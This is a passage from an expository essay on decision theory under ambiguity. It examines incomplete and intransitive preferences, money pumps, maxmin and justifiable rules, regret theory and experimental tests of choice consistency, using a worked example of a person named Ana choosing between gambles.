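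Behavioural economists usually explain people's attachment to the status quo by assuming that preferences change with what people own. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person as a series of different people, so nobody can judge whether a trade leaves that person better off. If Ana's preferences are incomplete but stable, we can still say that swapping f' for f makes her worse off. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to status quo maintenance and the sunk-cost effect. If that approach is right, the fact that Ana's rule gives weight to a sunk cost isn't enough to show that the rule is irrational.

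But under this rule, the gamble Ana ends up with depends on which one she happened to start with. The rule also gives no guidance when she owns nothing. Suppose she can open one of two boxes and take one gamble from it. Box 1 contains f and g, and box 2 contains f' and (13.9, 1.9). She might open box 1 and take f, although box 2 contained the better f', or open box 2 and take (13.9, 1.9), although box 1 contained the better g. Gustafsson describes a problem with this structure and credits it to Peter Hammond. The rule of remembering helps here, because under it she would take g from box 1 or f' from box 2.

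Keeping the status quo can also make Ana miss a sure gain. Suppose a trader offers her a $3.50 ticket that pays $10 if the word is a verb, and then a $6.20 ticket that pays $10 if it isn't. The first is worth between $3 and $4 to her and the second between $6 and $7, so neither is a clear improvement and she buys neither. Together they cost $9.70 and pay $10 whatever the word is. A risk-neutral person with a single probability would buy at least one, because the values of the two tickets must add up to $10. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational people must have exact probabilities.

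If Ana knows that both offers are coming, she can see that buying both tickets is better than buying neither. But if she turns down the first, she must buy the second to avoid ending up with neither, so her earlier choice matters again. Gustafsson's own argument does not rely on missed gains. Even people who maximise expected utility have to forgo a certain gain in some infinite series of offers, so he sees a sign of irrationality only when someone pays for what they could have kept. That problem doesn't arise with two tickets, and Ana's failure to buy either still looks like a mistake.

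### One ranking to defend and another to act on

Gilboa and colleagues accept that people may lack grounds for ranking two gambles and that they must eventually choose. They therefore model each person as having two rankings. The objective ranking contains the preferences that the person can convince others are right, and it may leave some gambles unranked. The subjective ranking, which guides the person's choices, is complete and contains the preferences that others cannot convince the person are wrong.

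For example, Ana can prove to anyone who likes money that f' is better than f, but not that f is better than g, because someone who puts the chance of a verb at 30% would disagree. If she has to choose and takes f, nobody can prove her wrong either.

Two conditions link the rankings:

- Consistency: if one gamble is at least as good as another in the objective ranking, it is also at least as good in the subjective one.
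- Caution: when a person compares a gamble on an uncertain event with an option whose odds don't depend on that event, the option with known odds is at least as good in the subjective ranking, unless the uncertain gamble is at least as good in the objective one.

Gilboa and colleagues consider an objective ranking that satisfies Bewley's axioms and a subjective ranking that is complete and transitive and satisfies continuity, monotonicity and certainty independence. They prove that consistency and caution hold exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single utility function produce both rankings, the objective one through Bewley's unanimity rule and the subjective one through maxmin expected utility.

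We can see why by comparing g with sure sums of money. At every probability in Ana's range, g is worth at least $9.20, so by consistency she ranks it at least as high as a sure $9.20. If the sure sum is even one cent higher, g is worth less than that sum when the chance of a verb is 40%. She cannot prove that g is at least as good, so by caution she ranks the sure sum at least as high. So g is worth exactly $9.20 to her, its worst case. By the same reasoning, f is worth $9.60 and f' is worth $10.10, so Ana refuses to swap f' for g.

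Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume in their original 1989 theorem that people like to hedge, but here that follows from caution. If caution also breaks ties in favour of known odds, the theorem holds without assuming certainty independence or monotonicity for the subjective ranking.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution is a demanding condition and that judging gambles by their worst case can seem extreme. Without caution, the subjective ranking can use a smaller set of probabilities. If that ranking must also satisfy full independence, the set shrinks to a single probability from the original set, and some may find the choice of that probability arbitrary. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) also starts from a Bewley ranking and connects it to a wider family of models of ambiguity aversion.

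Maxmin protects Ana from the two swaps, but it violates independence, which creates another problem. Suppose she will toss a coin. On tails she gets (2, 14), and on heads she can choose between g and a sure $9.30. If it lands heads, she will take the $9.30, because g is worth only $9.20 to her. Before the toss, though, she would pay up to 55 cents to commit to g, even though she could choose it for free afterward. This is because a toss between g and (2, 14) is worth $8 whatever the word is, while a toss between $9.30 and (2, 14) is worth only $7.45 in the worst case (our calculation).

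Gilboa and colleagues think violating independence is defensible, because mixing two gambles can remove uncertainty. That explains why Ana values the hedge before the toss, but she still has to pay to commit herself to it. If she used a single probability, she would avoid both this cost and the loss from the two swaps.

### When the evidence does not settle the odds

Ana may still have a good reason not to use a single probability. In the list that Nielsen and Rigotti gave their subjects, 10 of the 30 recent words were verbs. A risk-neutral person prefers g if the chance of a verb is below about 36% and f if it is higher. But 30 words are far too few to tell whether the true chance is above or below 36%, since the margin of error is about 17 percentage points (our arithmetic).

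Suppose two people both follow standard Bayesian rules but start from different assumptions. One starts by treating every possible chance of a verb as equally likely, and after seeing the list estimates the chance at 11/32, or about 34%. The other starts with a guess of 50%, gives it as much weight as ten observed words, and arrives at 15/40, or 37.5%. The first prefers g and the second prefers f. Both have complete rankings and saw the same words, so their disagreement comes from their starting assumptions. Someone with no reason to favour either assumption has no more reason to prefer g than f. Gilboa and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a goal of reasoning, not its starting point.

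A defender of completeness can answer that Ana could adopt 35% as a working figure without claiming that the evidence singles out that number. This would protect her from all the losses described above, but she would have to let tiny differences decide her preferences. At 35%, g is worth $9.80 and f is worth $9.70, so she must prefer g, but if someone adds 11 cents to both payoffs of f, she must prefer f. She could give no reason for the switch except the figure she picked. Using the figure does no harm in a single choice between f and g, since she had no objection to taking either, but her choosing g wouldn't show that she thought it was better.

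A range of probabilities can also be too precise. Because Ana's range starts at exactly 30%, adding a cent or two to f can change whether she can rank it against g. If the evidence doesn't justify settling on 35%, it doesn't justify setting the end of the range at 30% either. Broome has argued that many apparent cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one option is better. Gustafsson's earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), makes a similar distinction between incomplete and indeterminate preferences, using the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

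The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable. This is easier to accept for careers, which involve different kinds of value, than for gambles that all pay in dollars. It could apply to f and g if Ana regards safety and a high average payoff as separate values. But a trader could offer her the same swaps whether the gap in her ranking comes from parity, vagueness or incomparability, so none of these descriptions is enough to answer the money-pump argument.

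The argument from missing evidence also applies only to gaps that come from vague beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti told people the odds, which is all the information about the event they could need, and 37% still reported at least one gap. Anyone who defends those gaps as rational has to argue, as Aumann did with the cocoa, that people don't need exact tastes either.

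## Must preferences be transitive when probabilities are unknown?

Ana is risk-neutral and thinks the chance of a verb is between 30% and 40%. Under Bewley's rule, she cannot rank f = (9, 11) and g = (14, 2). Maxmin ranks them but violates independence. She can also rank every pair and keep independence if she gives up transitivity. Whether that is irrational depends largely on whether "prefer" means what she picks or what she thinks is better. The most thorough test of choices under partly unknown odds finds many contradictions, but it cannot show which axiom people violate.

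### One supporting probability is enough

Lehrer and Teper (2011), in *Justifiable preferences*, studied a rule that replaces Bewley's "every" with "some":

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f; π, u) ≥ EU(g; π, u) for at least one π in Π.

At any single probability, one of two gambles does at least as well as the other, so this rule ranks every pair. Ana is indifferent between f and g because f is better if the chance of a verb is 40% and g is better if it is 30%. She is also indifferent between g and f' = (9.5, 11.5), because g is still better at 30%. But she strictly prefers f' to f, which pays fifty cents less whatever the word is, so her indifference is not transitive.

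| | Bewley | Maxmin | Justifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f' and f | Prefers f' | Prefers f' | Prefers f' |
| f' and g | Cannot rank | Prefers f' | Indifferent |
| f and g | Cannot rank | Prefers f | Indifferent |
| Axiom violated | Completeness | Independence | Transitivity |

Only her indifference is intransitive. Her strict preferences never form a cycle, because she strictly prefers one gamble to another only if it is better at every probability in her range.

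Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, compare the last two rules to ways of playing a game against nature. Maxmin suits a player who thinks nature is trying to harm them, while the justifiable rule suits one who thinks nature is neutral and who is content with any choice that would be right against some move nature might make.

This rule violates the small-improvement test's assumption that a small improvement to one gamble breaks indifference. Ana is indifferent between f and g, and stays indifferent after f improves by fifty cents, so an experimenter could mistake her indifference for an inability to rank them. The experimenter can tell from her answers that she violates completeness or transitivity, but can't tell which one.

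### Recovering the gaps from the choices

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the two rules as descriptions of the same person. Bewley's rule describes what the person thinks is better, and the justifiable rule describes what they might choose. The two rankings share one set of probabilities and one utility function if both are suitably continuous, the first satisfies Bewley's axioms, and two conditions link them:

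- If the person does not judge f to be at least as good as g, they might choose g.
- If f is better than g at every probability in the set, they never choose g.

An observer who knew everything the person might choose could then usually work out their judgements. The person judges f to be at least as good as g if anything they might choose over f is also something they might choose over g, and if they might choose f over anything they might choose g over. (The proof needs the possible outcomes not to include both a best and a worst one.)

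Ana's choices fail this test in both directions. She might choose g over f', but never f over f', so she does not judge f to be at least as good as g. She might choose f over (14.1, 2.1), but never g over (14.1, 2.1), so she does not judge g to be at least as good as f. In effect, the observer has run the small-improvement test twice, once with each gamble improved.

In a more flexible version, the person needs a bigger advantage before acting on a less plausible probability. Suppose Ana finds 35% the most plausible figure. She acts on 30% or 40% only if one gamble is better by at least 50 cents at that figure, and the required advantage shrinks steadily for figures closer to 35%. She might still choose either f or g, but she always chooses f' over g, because g is only 30 cents better at 30%. An improvement of 50 cents now settles her choice, although her judgements are the same as before.

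### Picking and judging

Completeness and transitivity are most plausible on different readings of "prefer". If it means what people pick, completeness is almost automatic because they have to pick something, but it is less clear why their picks must be transitive. If it means what they judge to be better, transitivity is hard to deny, but they may have no judgement about some pairs. Mandler (2005) argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that intransitive choices can be rational when the underlying preferences are incomplete.

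Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, give each person two rankings. The core ranking contains the comparisons the person finds easy. It is transitive but may have gaps. The revealed ranking records what the person picks from each pair. It is complete but may contain cycles. Two conditions link them:

- If the core ranking puts x strictly above y, the person never picks y over x.
- If the person picks x over y, and y is at least as good as z in the core ranking, they also pick x over z. The same holds if the easy comparison comes first.

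For example, a third gamble, (12, 6), is worth $10.20 to Ana at a 30% chance of a verb and $9.60 at 40%, and she cannot rank it against f or g. Suppose she uses a rule of thumb for hard choices. She rejects a gamble if its lower payoff is more than $5 below the other's, and otherwise picks the one with the higher top payoff. She then picks f over g, g over (12, 6), and (12, 6) over f. Her picks form a cycle, but none of them contradicts a judgement she has made. Something like this could explain why Nielsen and Rigotti found more intransitive triples when subjects had to pick than when they could say "don't know".

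When there are more than two options, Nishimura and Ok assume that a person first discards any option that is clearly worse than another, then chooses from the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If Ana can have f, g or (12, 6), that group contains all three. If f' is also available, she discards f, and the remaining three form a new cycle. She might choose any of those three, but she never chooses f when f' is available.

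*Justifiable choice* proposes a different rule for larger menus, under which a person chooses an option only if it is the best on the menu at some probability. Of Ana's first three gambles, g is best if the chance of a verb is below a third, f is best if it is above 37.5%, and (12, 6) is best in between. Under this rule, she would never choose (11, 6.6) from a menu that included f and g, because although it beats f at 30% and g at 40%, it does not beat both at any single probability.

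### When do cycles cost money?

Suppose an experimenter offers Ana each pair from f, g and (12, 6), and pays for one choice at random. Because her picks form a cycle, she is equally likely to receive each gamble. With a strict ranking, she would receive her favourite two-thirds of the time and never her least favourite. But none of the six possible rankings is clearly better for her than the cycle, because none would give her a higher average payoff at both 30% and 40% (our calculation).

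Ana can lose money, however, if she applies her rule of thumb to a series of swaps. Suppose she starts with f'. She swaps it for (12, 6), then (12, 6) for g, and then g for f, and has lost fifty cents whatever the word is. Her rule requires each of these swaps, whereas in the two-swap money pump she had no preference either way.

The earlier defences against the money pump still work, and she can use them without changing what she picks from a fresh pair. She can block the first swap by keeping the status quo, as Mandler suggests, and the last by remembering what she gave up. Both defences rely on her judgements, which are transitive.

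She could also leave every hard choice to the same adviser. Nishimura and Ok show that if the adviser's ranking is complete, transitive and agrees with all her easy comparisons, her strict choices never form a cycle.

### Cycles caused by regret

People can also have intransitive preferences with no gaps at all. In the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people care about how a gamble's payoff compares with what the rejected gamble would have paid. If event i has probability pᵢ, then

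x ≽ y if and only if Σ pᵢ · Q(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)) ≥ 0.

The function Q converts each difference in utility into regret or rejoicing, and gives large differences more than proportional weight. Nishimura and Ok note that such preferences are always complete, but not transitive if there are at least three possible events. Suppose one roll of a fair die decides the following gambles:

| Die shows | A | B | C |
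| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| 3 or 4 | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| 5 or 6 | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Each gamble is equally likely to pay $0, $10 or $20, so anyone who cares only about the chances of each payoff is indifferent between them. But someone with linear utility might feel regret that grows with the square of the difference between the two gambles' payoffs. Gamble A pays $10 less than B on four faces of the die and $20 more on the other two. Counting A's shortfalls as negative, the average squared difference is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, which is positive, so this person prefers A to B. By the same calculation, they prefer B to C and C to A.

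This person knows the odds and has a definite preference in every pair. They would pay up to $2.42 to swap B for A (our calculation), and the same for each other swap in the cycle. At $2 a swap, three swaps would leave them back where they started and $6 poorer. Someone whose cycle comes from gaps in their preferences does not think any of the swaps is an improvement, so they may refuse to pay even a small fee. An experimenter could therefore charge for swaps to help tell the two kinds of cycle apart.

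One defence of cyclic preferences is that getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid $20 is a different outcome from getting nothing when it would have paid $10, because the regret differs. If we count these as separate outcomes, the person never ranks the same three things in a circle. But redescribing outcomes this way could excuse almost any cycle, so the defence needs independent evidence that the person feels the regret.

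Regret theory originally dealt with known odds, but it also applies when people form their own beliefs about the odds. In that case, a person assigns a single probability to each event and violates only transitivity.

### Is transitivity a requirement of rationality?

Veit (2024) writes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that economists have challenged transitivity for more than seventy years, yet introductory textbooks still rely on models that assume it. Besides the money pump, defenders of transitivity often appeal to the meaning of "better". They argue that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must have more value than C, just as A must be taller than C if A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

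This works only if each option has a value of its own, whatever it is compared with. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that transitivity is a requirement only in some cases. It relies on the idea, as in regret theory, that the value people attach to a difference between two options need not rise in proportion to the difference. This is a good reply for people who care about what they missed, but a weaker one for someone like Ana, who cares only about how much money she gets.

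Another argument is that a strict cycle leaves a person with no defensible choice from the three options, because whichever they take, they think another is better. This is a serious problem for regret theory, which needs a further rule for choosing among three gambles. The argument doesn't apply to Ana's rule of thumb, because she doesn't think any of her three gambles is better than another.

When probabilities are unknown, we return to Rabinowicz's point that no single probability in Ana's range supports both swapping f' for g and swapping g for f. She can answer that the evidence allows the whole range. That answer is reasonable for two separate choices but much weaker when both swaps depend on the same word. She needs to be consistent across linked choices, which does not require her choices between isolated pairs to be transitive.

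### Fifty portfolios

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah test whether people choose as if they had a complete and transitive ranking. They use data that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three assets in 50 rounds. One of three events would occur, and each asset paid out only if its own event did. Subjects knew that one event had a probability of one third, but not the probabilities of the other two. Asset prices varied at random between rounds, and subjects were paid for only one round.

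The test checks whether a subject's choices contradict each other. In a simplified example with two assets, the subject has 180 to spend in each round.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Purchase | Cost of the other round's purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 of A and 24 of B | 171 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 4 | 24 of A and 15 of B | 171 |

In round 1, the subject could have bought the round 2 portfolio and had 9 left over to buy more of both assets. Choosing the round 1 portfolio anyway suggests that they prefer it. But in round 2 they chose the round 2 portfolio when they could have bought the round 1 portfolio. No utility function that rises with the payoffs can explain both choices. Contradictions can also involve three or more portfolios. Sydney Afriat proved that a subject's choices fit some well-behaved utility function exactly when they contain neither kind of contradiction.

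Few people avoid every contradiction in 50 rounds, so the researchers also calculate an efficiency score. In the example, each rejected portfolio cost 95% of the budget. If we count a choice as evidence only against portfolios that cost less than 95% of the budget, the contradiction disappears, so the score is 0.95. It is as if the subject had wasted up to 5% of their money by choosing inconsistently.

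Only 20 of the 154 subjects (13%) were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function, but most of the others came close. A comparison group of 168 people did the same task knowing that each event had a probability of one third.

| | Odds partly unknown | Odds known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory pairs, median subject | 4 | 4 |
| Budget wasted, median subject | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Budget wasted, 75th percentile | 7.6% | 8.7% |
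| Budget wasted, 90th percentile | 13.6% | 17.2% |

The two sets of scores did not differ significantly in a statistical test. With samples this size, the test could miss a difference of up to about 15 percentage points in the share of subjects above a given score (our calculation), but the medians are nearly the same.

If unknown odds created many gaps, and people filled them arbitrarily, choices should have been less consistent when the odds were unknown. This result therefore agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that stating the odds hardly changes how many people report gaps. But subjects may still have had vague beliefs about the odds. Nothing in the experiment favoured either of the two uncertain events, so a subject with no idea of the odds could treat them as equally likely and choose consistently.

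Unknown odds affected what people bought. Many tended to buy similar amounts of the two assets with unknown odds, which makes the payoff depend less on which event occurs. Under expected utility with equal probabilities, 29% of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 68% under a broad class of complete and transitive preferences that allows for ambiguity aversion. The broader class always fits at least as well, but the improvement was larger than for simulated subjects who departed from equal probabilities at random. So people seem to respond to ambiguity mainly in ways consistent with complete and transitive preferences.

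### Why budget choices test both axioms at once

Dembo and colleagues interpret a contradiction between two portfolios as a failure of completeness, and a longer cycle with no contradictory pair as a failure of transitivity. All 134 subjects with any contradiction had at least one contradictory pair, and 25 of them also had longer cycles with no such pair. They conclude that the departures come from both incompleteness and intransitivity.

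The data don't support such a clean division. Suppose the subject in the example has logarithmic utility, and so spends on each asset in proportion to the probability of its event. In round 1 they spent 60 on A and 120 on B, as if A's event had a one-in-three chance, and in round 2 they spent as if it had a two-in-three chance. At least three kinds of people could do this:

- someone who follows Bewley's rule with a range from one third to two thirds, cannot rank the two portfolios, and picks a different one each time
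- someone with the same range who follows the justifiable rule, and so has complete but intransitive preferences
- someone with a complete and transitive ranking who changed their mind about the odds or made a mistake.

Subjects had to pick a portfolio in every round and could not report being indifferent or unsure, so their choices don't show whether they preferred the portfolio they picked, were indifferent or were unsure. Inferring incompleteness from a contradictory pair requires assuming that anyone who finds one portfolio at least as good as an improved version of another strictly prefers it to the original version. This is a limited form of transitivity, and justifiable preferences violate it. The longer cycles don't test transitivity alone either. Ana's judgements are transitive but incomplete, and her choices still cycle through f, g and (12, 6) without a contradictory pair.

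Repeated choices and response times can help rule out mistakes as the cause of a cycle. *Identifying non transitive preferences* uses both and, in two datasets, finds some cycles that no model combining transitive preferences with random errors can explain. But someone with transitive judgements could still produce such cycles by settling hard choices with a fixed rule of thumb, as Ana does.

The same person may also violate both completeness and transitivity. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, prove that sets of utility functions can represent such preferences. Their theorem covers nearly any continuous pattern of preferences, so it yields few testable predictions. Dembo and colleagues call for a more specific model that keeps a version of independence.

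Under a rule in Lehrer and Teper's paper, preferences can violate both completeness and transitivity but still satisfy independence. Suppose Ana consults several panels of experts, and each expert has a single probability for each event. She treats one gamble as at least as good as another if everyone on at least one panel agrees that it is. If two panels unanimously favour different gambles, she is indifferent, and if every panel is divided, she cannot rank them. With a single panel this is Bewley's rule, and with one expert on each panel it is the justifiable rule. Her preferences can be both incomplete and intransitive in the cases between these two. To test the rule, an experimenter would have to let subjects report being indifferent separately from being unable to rank the gambles, which budget choices do not allow.
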